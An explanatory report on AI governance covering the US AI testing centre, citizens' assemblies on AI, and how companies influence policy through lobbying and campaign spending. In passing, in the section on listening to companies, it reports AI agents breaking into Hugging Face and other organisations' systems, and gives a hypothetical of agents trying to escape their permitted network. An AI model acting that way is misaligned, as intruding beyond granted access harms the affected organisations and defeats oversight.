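The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main tasks stayed about the same. The center tested models for dangerous capabilities, worked on voluntary standards and served as the industry's point of contact in the government. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

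In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier, to resign. Some officials thought this was connected to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May the White House had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on testing. The centre kept evaluating models for internal use.

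CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre.

The Associated Press then reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials. The centre still had no permanent director. La Nación's version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts the centre's yearly budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what the British government spends on its equivalent.

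Critics feared that the White House could change or hold back findings that embarrassed technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, added that treating safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what government testing was for if companies were also hiring their own evaluators. The best answer is that a company can limit the access of an evaluator it hires or stop using that evaluator, as the AP story notes. A government tester with a legal right of access would not have this problem, but the centre mostly relies on agreements with developers.

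Others saw an advantage in the move, since staff who work close to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This is a fair point, because a test result is of little use if it reaches the president's advisers after they have decided what to do about a model.

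The administration has said less about the loss of publications. In June a White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI plans and that the whole administration was working closely together. In November the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and instead pointed to the new force and the report Trump had commissioned from PCAST.

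The centre was never fully independent, because it already answered to a member of Trump's cabinet. The halt to its reports is more serious than the change of supervisor. While the centre published its assessments, researchers could compare them with the developers' claims, and anyone could notice if the findings became suspiciously favourable. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

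Kratsios now helps to oversee the centre and also co-chairs PCAST, so he could give the council test results that no company controls. Those results would make its report on AI risk much better, but readers won't be able to check whether the council used them fairly unless the centre can publish again.

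## What do assemblies of ordinary citizens add?

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, so few will have a stake in the AI industry. By contrast, most members of the US president's science council run technology companies or invest in them. But most assembly members will know little about AI when they arrive. Several countries have held assemblies on AI since 2023, but it is hard to find a law that changed as a result.

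### From the invitation to the vote

Organisers send invitations to thousands of people picked at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that resembles the population in features such as age, sex and education. They often pay members and cover practical needs such as childcare, because otherwise mainly people with money and free weekends would come.

The members then spend a day or more learning about the subject from briefings and by questioning witnesses, who are experts and interested parties. After that they discuss it in small groups, each with a facilitator who tries to stop the most confident people from doing all the talking. The groups draft proposals, and the whole assembly votes on them.

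The sponsor, usually a government or parliament, should then reply. A good sponsor promises in advance to answer each recommendation by a set date and to give reasons for rejecting any. The law seldom requires this, so a lot depends on what the sponsor promised before it knew what the citizens would recommend.

### Sixty seats and 1,000 volunteers

Suppose an assembly has 60 seats and 1,000 people volunteer. Of these, 600 are graduates, although graduates make up only 35% of the population. If the organisers drew 60 names at random, they would get about 36 graduates. To match the population they need 21, so they draw 21 names at random from the 600 graduates and 39 from the 400 others. Each graduate who volunteered then has a 3.5% chance of a seat, while each non-graduate has a 9.75% chance, almost three times as high.

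This stops looking unfair to graduates once we consider who was invited. Suppose the organisers sent 20,000 letters, 35% of them to graduates.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | 13,000 |
| Volunteered | 600 | 400 |
| Got a seat | 21 | 39 |
| Chance of a seat for a volunteer | 3.5% | 9.75% |
| Chance of a seat for someone who received a letter | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Graduates were more willing than non-graduates to volunteer. The quota only offset this difference, so graduates and non-graduates who received a letter had the same chance of joining the assembly.

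With a single quota, organisers can hold a separate lottery for each group. Real assemblies have quotas for age, sex, region and education, and each volunteer counts towards all of them, so organisers cannot fill the quotas separately. Older software picked people one by one and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that this left some volunteers with almost no chance of being selected. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. Their average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest had at most 0.03%.

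Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, builds a list of possible assemblies that meet every quota. It gives each assembly a probability so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection gets as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. When adding another assembly to the list would no longer help, one is drawn at random using these probabilities. In the assembly with 110 seats, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten real assemblies and found it fairer in all ten, and substantially fairer in nine.

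The list may contain only a few assemblies, so whether one volunteer is chosen can depend heavily on whether another is. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every assembly that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. It is as if the organisers repeatedly drew a fresh set of 60 names at random until one met the quotas. The paper's faster version of this procedure worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and tended to produce a wider mix of people, but it made volunteers' chances of being chosen less equal than LEXIMIN does.

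Neither algorithm can balance a feature that the organisers did not measure. Even when each measured feature is balanced, combinations of them may not be. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that an assembly might have the right number of women and the right number of young people but hardly any young women. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, expresses doubt that quotas can make up for a very unrepresentative set of volunteers.

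An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 supports both sides of this argument. The organisers sent 7,000 letters, and 177 people were willing and able to give up four days, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The weighted draw reduced the share of graduates from 49.2% of these volunteers to 37.5% of the 40 members. But the members were also regular voters, which the draw did not take into account. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off some people who felt they didn't know enough about AI, and an assembly most needs these people if it is to represent everyone.

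### Panels that governments commissioned

While Belgium chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry held a citizens' panel on AI. The ministry sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 acceptances and filled 60 seats, according to the Belgian Presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024). The ministry aimed half the invitations at people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, because they volunteer less often, and it wanted a third of the members to be aged 16 to 25. Even so, 28 of the 60 members had been through higher education, about three more than the target. Each member received €320 for three weekends, and only three dropped out.

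The ministry asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, and what governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The members tried out 15 AI applications, questioned experts and chose their own themes. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, explains that the ministry wanted a "citizen vision" and not a list of recommendations. The organisers worried that technical recommendations would soon be obsolete.

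The members produced nine key messages, most of them broad. The message on work, for example, was that AI should help people without replacing them. But the text under the messages contains more specific ideas, such as a robot tax to pay for retraining, a minimum age for certain applications, and labels on AI-generated works that name the artists they drew on. The members also warned that the few companies developing AI could become a danger to democracy. They voted on each message separately and passed all nine almost unanimously. The organisers printed the objections of those who disagreed, which the EU's scientific panel is not required to do under its rules.

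The citizens presented their work to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). In a speech republished by the Czech site kurzy.cz, Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, congratulated them and said she hoped politicians would "learn to trust citizens a bit more". But the panel first met two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, too late to change it. The panel noticed gaps between that law and its own concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment, according to an announcement carried by Press Club Brussels.

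The European Commission also holds citizens' panels, in which AI has been one topic among many. The Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations* describes a panel from autumn 2025 that made 24 recommendations, which the Commission said it was reviewing. Another panel, of about 150 people from all 27 member states, worked for three months and gave Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reported that AI was among the subjects this panel discussed. Virkkunen called the panel's work "thoughtful and valuable", and the Commission said the proposals would inform its policy, but neither this reply nor the one to the autumn 2025 panel committed the Commission to a particular proposal.

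### Panels with other sponsors

In the week of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a small group of people from across England followed news of the talks and attended the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside them. The campaign group Connected by Data organised this People's Panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others, according to its *People's Panel on AI*. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) records the panel's first recommendation, a global governing body for AI in which citizens would take part. The British government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to respond.

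Connected by Data campaigns for giving the public more say over data and AI, so this recommendation suited it. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sponsored a Swiss assembly whose 40 members made 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and long-term research funding, which would presumably suit a university too. The members may well have reached these conclusions without steering. But a sponsor's interests matter here, as they do when a company pays for a study.

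AI companies have run their own exercises, as the Innovation in Politics Institute mentions in its account of the Belgian panel. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together over 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. That year, about 1,000 Americans also proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot in a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Few governments have used the public's answers so directly, but Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the answers. The participants voted online without deliberating, so the project was closer to a poll than to an assembly.

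### Canada's 30-day consultation

In 2025, the Canadian government took advice on its national AI strategy from an appointed task force of 28 people and a public consultation that ran from 1 to 31 October, but it chose no participants by lot. The task force members produced 32 reports, and individuals and organisations sent in more than 11,300 submissions, according to Digital Journal.

About 40 organisations and more than 120 individuals signed an open letter of protest, according to the Centre for Free Expression at Toronto Metropolitan University. The letter, which the civil liberties association BCCLA published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, demanded a deadline in February 2026 and a more representative task force. The signatories also wanted the government to rewrite its survey, which they considered biased. Canadian Lawyer's *People's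 Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation* reported their complaint that the task force favoured industry. A separate coalition proposed keeping the task force but adding a council for civil society and communities, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*.

The critics then launched their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, on 21 January 2026 (ICLMG, *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, 2026). They took submissions until 15 March and forwarded them to government officials and three parliamentary committees.

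The government's consultation drew almost 200 times as many submissions as the Belgian panel had members, but it is a worse guide to what the public thinks. Most people who write to a ministry about AI have strong opinions or a job that requires it. The People's Consultation has the same weakness. It included groups that the task force had neglected, but its results don't show whether most Canadians agree with them.

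Open consultations do have one advantage over a lottery, which is that people affected by a technology can come forward themselves. In Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026), Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the research group, said that those hardest hit by a technology "often see the future first". Suppose an AI system wrongly cuts off benefits to a group that makes up 1% of the population. An assembly of 60 people chosen at random has a 55% chance of including nobody from that group. It may then never hear about the problem unless the organisers invite someone affected as a witness.

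### Whom do 60 people speak for?

The case for assemblies starts from public distrust of the people who make decisions about AI. In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities, and only 10% trusted technology companies such as Google and OpenAI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, but that they disagree about who should do it. Rose, who works for IBM but wrote in his own name, thinks that involving the public could make AI rules more legitimate.

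An assembly's members have no investors to satisfy and no prospect of reappointment. An employee of an AI company could still be selected by chance. Belgium excluded politicians, party staff and serving diplomats but did not list technology workers among the exclusions. One such member among 60 would do little harm, though, and a company can't arrange for several to be selected. Members do have interests as workers and parents, but the public shares them.

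The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the rest of the public did not choose an assembly's members and would have to defer to them blindly. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes her remark that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Her objection is strong against an assembly that makes law but much weaker against one that only advises, because the decisions still rest with elected politicians, whom voters can remove.

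There is little evidence so far that assemblies on AI restore trust in government. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the panel. On a scale of 1 to 5, trust in politics rose from 2.8 to 3.0, and trust in the European institutions fell from 3.5 to 3.4. Members became more confident that people drawn by lot could develop a vision on complex issues, with the average rising from 3.8 to 4.4, but they were judging their own work.

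### Who decides what the citizens hear?

Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian panel and accuse its organisers of "citizenwashing", or using citizens to make existing policy look democratic. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. A suggested reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. A moderator cut off one member who asked why a session on defence had covered the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, though the expert briefly returned to the point later.

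The most serious accusation, from Petit and Oleart, is that the organisers thought the members had become too critical of AI and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the line-up. This makes the other results of the questionnaire hard to interpret. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 during the panel (46%, though the organisers give 26%). Worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the organisers may have picked speakers to reassure them.

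The questionnaire can't settle this because it measured attitudes, not knowledge, and no comparison group heard from different speakers. The low score on jobs is particularly odd, since the members warned in their own text of lost pay and rising unemployment.

Petit and Oleart overstate their case when they argue that the panel's proposals reproduced the interests of big technology companies. Those companies are unlikely to have asked for a robot tax or a warning about monopolies. But they are right that whoever chooses the witnesses has a lot of power. A simple remedy would be to let companies, unions and campaigners each nominate some of the speakers, and to require the organisers to publish their reasons for any later change to the list.

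### Could an assembly handle frontier AI?

The assemblies held so far have discussed AI in general, and no government appears to have commissioned one specifically on frontier AI. The Swiss members came close to the subject when they asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. They summed up their view as "good servant, bad master". A minister would find it hard to turn that into a rule about testing or releasing a model.

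Members of a citizens' assembly could discuss how much risk is acceptable if scientists gave them a clear account of the evidence, but the subject is too technical for them to judge a developer's safety tests after four or six days. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI, with local assemblies to work out specific policies. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) favours assemblies but urges supporters to ask which questions suit an assembly.

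*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for frontier models. It concerns model constitutions, in which developers set out the values and rules their models should follow. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Members would serve for two years, so they would have far more time to learn than the Belgians had.

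Frazier's council would choose between finished constitutions instead of writing its own, which is a sensible way to deal with the technical difficulty. But experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and the government's model-testing centre would assess each constitution. The White House has stopped that centre from publishing its assessments, so the council might depend on evidence that outsiders could not check.

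### Getting a reply

Petit and Oleart report that, at the end of the Belgian panel, a foreign ministry official guaranteed that the citizens' work would reach the political level. The members had hoped for more. They wrote in their introduction that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers "to do their share of the work".

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the usual example of how an assembly can affect policy. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* recounts that politicians had avoided the subject for years for fear of losing voters. Parliament commissioned the assembly, which recommended change, and voters then removed the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had two advantages over the Belgian panel. Its question was fairly definite, and the constitution required a public vote before the ban could be removed.

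More assemblies on AI may follow. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one, as one of 85 recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent assembly in the UK, made by a group of stakeholders who were not chosen by lot. Most rules on AI don't need a referendum, so no public vote would force a decision on what these assemblies recommend. Their sponsors could at least hold them before a bill is drafted and promise a written answer to each recommendation by a fixed date.

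## How do companies influence advice and what is done with it?

Officials who ask scientists or citizens for advice on AI usually hear from AI companies too. A company can lobby the official who receives a report, but it can also try to influence the process much earlier, while the government is still deciding what to ask and whom to ask.

Critics fear that this influence leads to regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the idea in 1971, wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In the classic version of his theory, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because they keep newcomers out. Later scholars also use the term for cases where companies get rules weakened.

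*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. It isn't capture if a company talks officials out of a bad rule, or if officials write a bad rule without any help from industry. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people have to agree on what the public interest is and then show that the company caused the harm. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

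### Where a company can act

| Point | What a company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Persuade officials which risks deserve attention | Workshops where companies describe the main harms from AI to policymakers |
| Membership | Put forward its staff, or experts who already agree with it | PCAST, where executives and investors hold 12 of the first 13 seats |
| Supply of data | Publish favourable results and keep others private | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
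| Funding of academics | Pay for laboratories, posts and computing power | University researchers who need a company's computers to study large models |
| Comments on drafts | Ask for softer wording | Google's and Microsoft's identical request to the drafters of the EU code on discrimination |
| Lobbying the recipient | Persuade officials to drop or weaken what the advisers proposed | Industry opposition to California's SB 53, which lost its compulsory audits |

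Company influence is easiest to see at the end of this process. Anyone can compare two versions of SB 53 and see that the audit requirement was dropped. But if a company persuades a ministry to ask its advisers about competitiveness instead of safety testing, there may be no earlier version of the question to compare. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the stage before anyone drafts a proposal was potentially the most important.

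### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

Interviewees named agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named advocacy (including lobbying and private meetings) in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. In seven interviews, they mentioned the status that officials give to technology executives, and one expert said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

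Companies can set the agenda by arguing that the United States must not regulate AI because regulation would make it lose a race with China. They can also move a debate into technical detail. One interviewee compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better than anyone else and can produce more easily.

Funding can influence academics without changing anyone's mind, because a company can support researchers who already agree with it. One interviewee described talking to a small group at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When asked whether they had ever had a tie to Google's DeepMind, a large share said they had.

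Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, which was Stigler's original concern. One thought that rules could add little to the barriers newcomers face when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion while the debate continues.

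The counts record how many interviews a method came up in, not how well it works. Interviewees had also seen a list of methods before they chose the important ones, which may have influenced their answers. The interviews are also old. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel in early 2024, before AI companies' backers began to spend tens of millions of dollars on elections.

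### What can 100 news articles show?

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. The team drew on these discussions and earlier research to list 27 patterns, such as lobbying, sponsoring events and hiring former officials. They then found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles.

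The experts collected 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 came from Reuters and were published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns were trying to shape public debate and breaking or stretching existing laws. Sixteen articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 contained complaints about red tape.

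A sample like this is good for finding out which methods exist. Someone designing conflict-of-interest rules could check which of the 27 patterns the rules miss. The sample can also show which arguments reach the news, which politicians and officials read too.

Counting articles can't show how common a method of influence is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected and in 3% of those from Reuters. The shares differ because the experts had gathered articles about capture, while Reuters was reporting on summits and negotiations. Neither set would include private meetings that were never made public.

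The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They picked exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35, so they settled the final labels by discussion.

The list is also broader than Wei and colleagues' definition, since it includes acts such as exaggerating what AI can do and breaking copyright law. A company that does either may deserve criticism, but it has captured a regulator only if officials respond by adopting worse rules or failing to enforce good ones. Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive and does not measure effects on regulation. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their data support.

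### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

A common worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments about AI that people and organisations sent to US federal agencies. The comments answered 40 proposed rules or requests for information.

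Businesses cited relatively few sources. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of the businesses' comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations did the same.

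This is evidence against one version of the worry, but it isn't strong evidence that companies lack influence. Counting citations does not measure their quality. A company can also describe its own test results without citing anything, or save its best evidence for a private meeting. Tran and colleagues point out that industry also has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They find it striking that companies that call for "evidence-based policymaking" put so little evidence in writing, and suspect that the call may be a way to delay rules.

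### Equal seats, unequal voices

A government can give companies and consumer groups the same number of seats and still hear much more from the companies. For *Understanding bias better*, Redert and Bursens (2024) interviewed 13 members of the councils that advise the EU's banking authority and its insurance and pensions authority. The law requires each 30-member council to balance industry with other interests and to include at least five independent academics.

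Eleven of the 13 members reported that discussions aimed at a consensus or compromise, and some had changed their minds after hearing the others. But eleven also said that they or their colleagues defended their own interests in the meetings.

The main difficulty was that industry members had more help. A bank's representative could ask a legal team to prepare for a meeting or draft part of a report, while a consumer representative often had no staff. The authorities paid for non-business members to travel to full meetings but not to the working groups that wrote the first drafts. As a result, business members often led the drafting and the others reacted to their text. One member said that when the issues became very technical, the discussion was mostly between the authority and the business representatives.

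These are the impressions of 13 people, only two of whom represented businesses. Banking rules are unusually technical, but rules for frontier AI are at least as technical, so the AI Act's advisory forum could have the same problem. Some of its non-profit members probably have less time to prepare than a large company's policy team.

Councils can still be better than open consultations at including charities and trade unions. Earlier research that Redert and Bursens cite found that these groups were more likely to get a seat on such councils than their small share of consultation responses would suggest.

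### What companies spend on lobbying and elections

US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) ("OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in Washington"). Each amount was a record for the company.

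The three figures add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review by the watchdog group POGO. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain why the total is higher than the sum of the three figures, so the lower figure is safer. POGO also found that the companies' spending had grown by 61% in a year, and that about half of the $37 million they had spent since the start of 2024 came in 2026.

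Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Apple spent $3.1 million, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. These companies also lobby on taxes, app stores and many other issues, so we can't tell from these figures how much they spent on frontier AI.

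Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but they do not have to state which side it took. OpenAI, for example, lobbied on testing frontier models' cyber abilities, safety oversight and copyright, but the filings don't show whether it wanted stricter or weaker tests. Wei and colleagues report that companies that publicly support AI regulation are often much less supportive in private.

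The number of meetings gives a rough idea of companies' access to European policymakers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023.

Campaign spending is larger than lobbying spending. A super PAC is an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records for two networks of super PACs. The networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to a summary of his analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is almost nine times what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending on lobbying in a record quarter.

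Leading the Future, the network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours light national rules. Public First, the network backed by people connected to Anthropic, wants stricter ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) ("AI companies pump millions of dollars into influencing US congressional elections").

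Of the $50.7 million, $21.3 million went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost his primary in June. This could discourage other legislators from turning expert advice into bills. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers.

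But money did not reliably win elections, and by the autumn, accepting the industry's help may have been as risky for a politician as losing it. Most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in close races in November lost, though it had spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win. Bores thought the spending had helped draw attention to AI. Arab48 reported a poll of over 3,000 likely voters in which about three quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate.

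### The case for listening to companies

Companies have information that nobody else has. They see models months before release, watch how hundreds of millions of people use them, and hold the logs when something goes wrong. The UN panel could describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely because the two companies had disclosed it. A panel that refused to deal with companies would have to write about older models and public experiments.

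Rules written without this knowledge may also fail. Suppose a regulator requires developers to report every attempt by an AI agent to get outside its permitted network. An engineer at a developer might point out that agents do this 10,000 times a day, nearly always because a program tries to download a routine update. Officials could miss the one serious escape among so many reports. With the engineer's help, they could write a definition that excludes routine updates but still covers the escape.

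Companies often want workable rules, because badly designed ones cost them money too. They also have to carry out the rules, and staff who understand the reason for a test will probably do it better than staff who only have to produce a certificate. In their paper on regulatory capture, Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential.

If AI companies were kept out, other interest groups would still try to influence the process. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others. These groups will also lobby an AI regulator. If only AI companies were excluded, officials might protect established professions at the expense of patients or clients who would benefit from cheaper services.

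This is a strong reason to ask companies for evidence and let them comment in public, but a weaker reason to let them decide what the evidence means. The engineer in the example can explain the logs as a witness, without voting on whether developers should have to report escapes. Officials also need a way to check what she tells them, because her employer would save money if they dropped the reporting rule.

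### When companies disagree

AI companies disagree about policy. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced systems. Nvidia and Meta argued against excessive regulation and did not support a slowdown, as Huo reported in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* for the American broadcaster NPR. NPR disclosed at the end of the report that it receives financial support from Anthropic.

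Each position fits the company's business to some extent. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, and a slower pace might make it harder for others to catch up, which is close to what Stigler described. But they also had good reasons to worry, because their own agents had just broken into other organisations' systems. An official can't infer a company's motives from its position, but she can judge the argument for slowing down without knowing them, by asking whether it would hold if a university had made it.

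There are divisions within companies as well. Brockman funded a campaign against strict rules in the same year that OpenAI asked for a slowdown. He withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Disagreement between companies can help officials judge their claims. A developer's claim that outside testing is impossible is much less convincing if a rival already does it. But officials should still ask people outside the industry, because companies that disagree about the pace of development may all prefer not to pay for audits. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. There are decent safety reasons for this protection, but it could also make it easier for companies to agree on what to tell the government.

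### How officials weigh advice against cost

Officials who receive a panel's report also have to consider what it would cost to follow it. They usually rely on an impact assessment, which compares the estimated costs and benefits of several options, including doing nothing. US agencies have to prepare one for their most important rules, and the European Commission normally prepares one before it proposes a major law.

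Suppose a panel recommends an outside audit of every frontier model before release. If ten developers each release four models a year and an audit costs $2 million, the rule would cost $80 million a year. The panel is worried about a kind of accident that would cause $10 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of such an accident by at least 0.8 percentage points, since 0.8% of $10 billion is $80 million.

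Companies can change this result by supplying the cost estimates. If they say that delays raise the true cost of an audit to $5 million, the rule has to reduce the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. They may be right, but few outsiders can check. Nobody can measure the benefit in advance, so a cautious official may give more weight to the cost because it is a specific dollar figure. The official would do better to ask the companies for their accounts and ask the panel whether a reduction of 0.8 points is plausible.

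Consultation lets everyone else respond. When a US agency writes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it decides. Congress has no such duties and can pass or reject an AI bill without answering comments.

An agency can consider a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love, who examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of their references to comments, agencies made no change to the binding text. They often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so to protect the rule in court. Other research finds that comments do change rules, and that businesses have more influence than other commenters.

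A duty to "comply or explain" is stricter, because officials must either follow the advice or publish their reasons for rejecting it. The EU's banking and insurance authorities have a version of this duty. They must report how they used their councils' advice, or why they did not use it. The European Commission has no similar duty when it closes an alert from its AI panel. An explanation can be empty, but if an official has to write that audits would cost too much, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask to see the figures.

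### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Researchers have recommended many protections against capture but tested few of them. There is fairly good evidence that open consultation gives officials material they would miss if they met only companies. In the study by Tran and colleagues, universities and civil society groups cited much more research than companies did. This doesn't prove that the rules improved as a result.

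Reserving seats for different interests is probably not enough, judging by the EU's financial councils. The members Redert and Bursens interviewed wanted the authorities to reduce the disadvantages some of them faced. Governments could, for example, pay consumer groups for drafting work or lend them a lawyer. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would change the advice, but it would address the problem members described.

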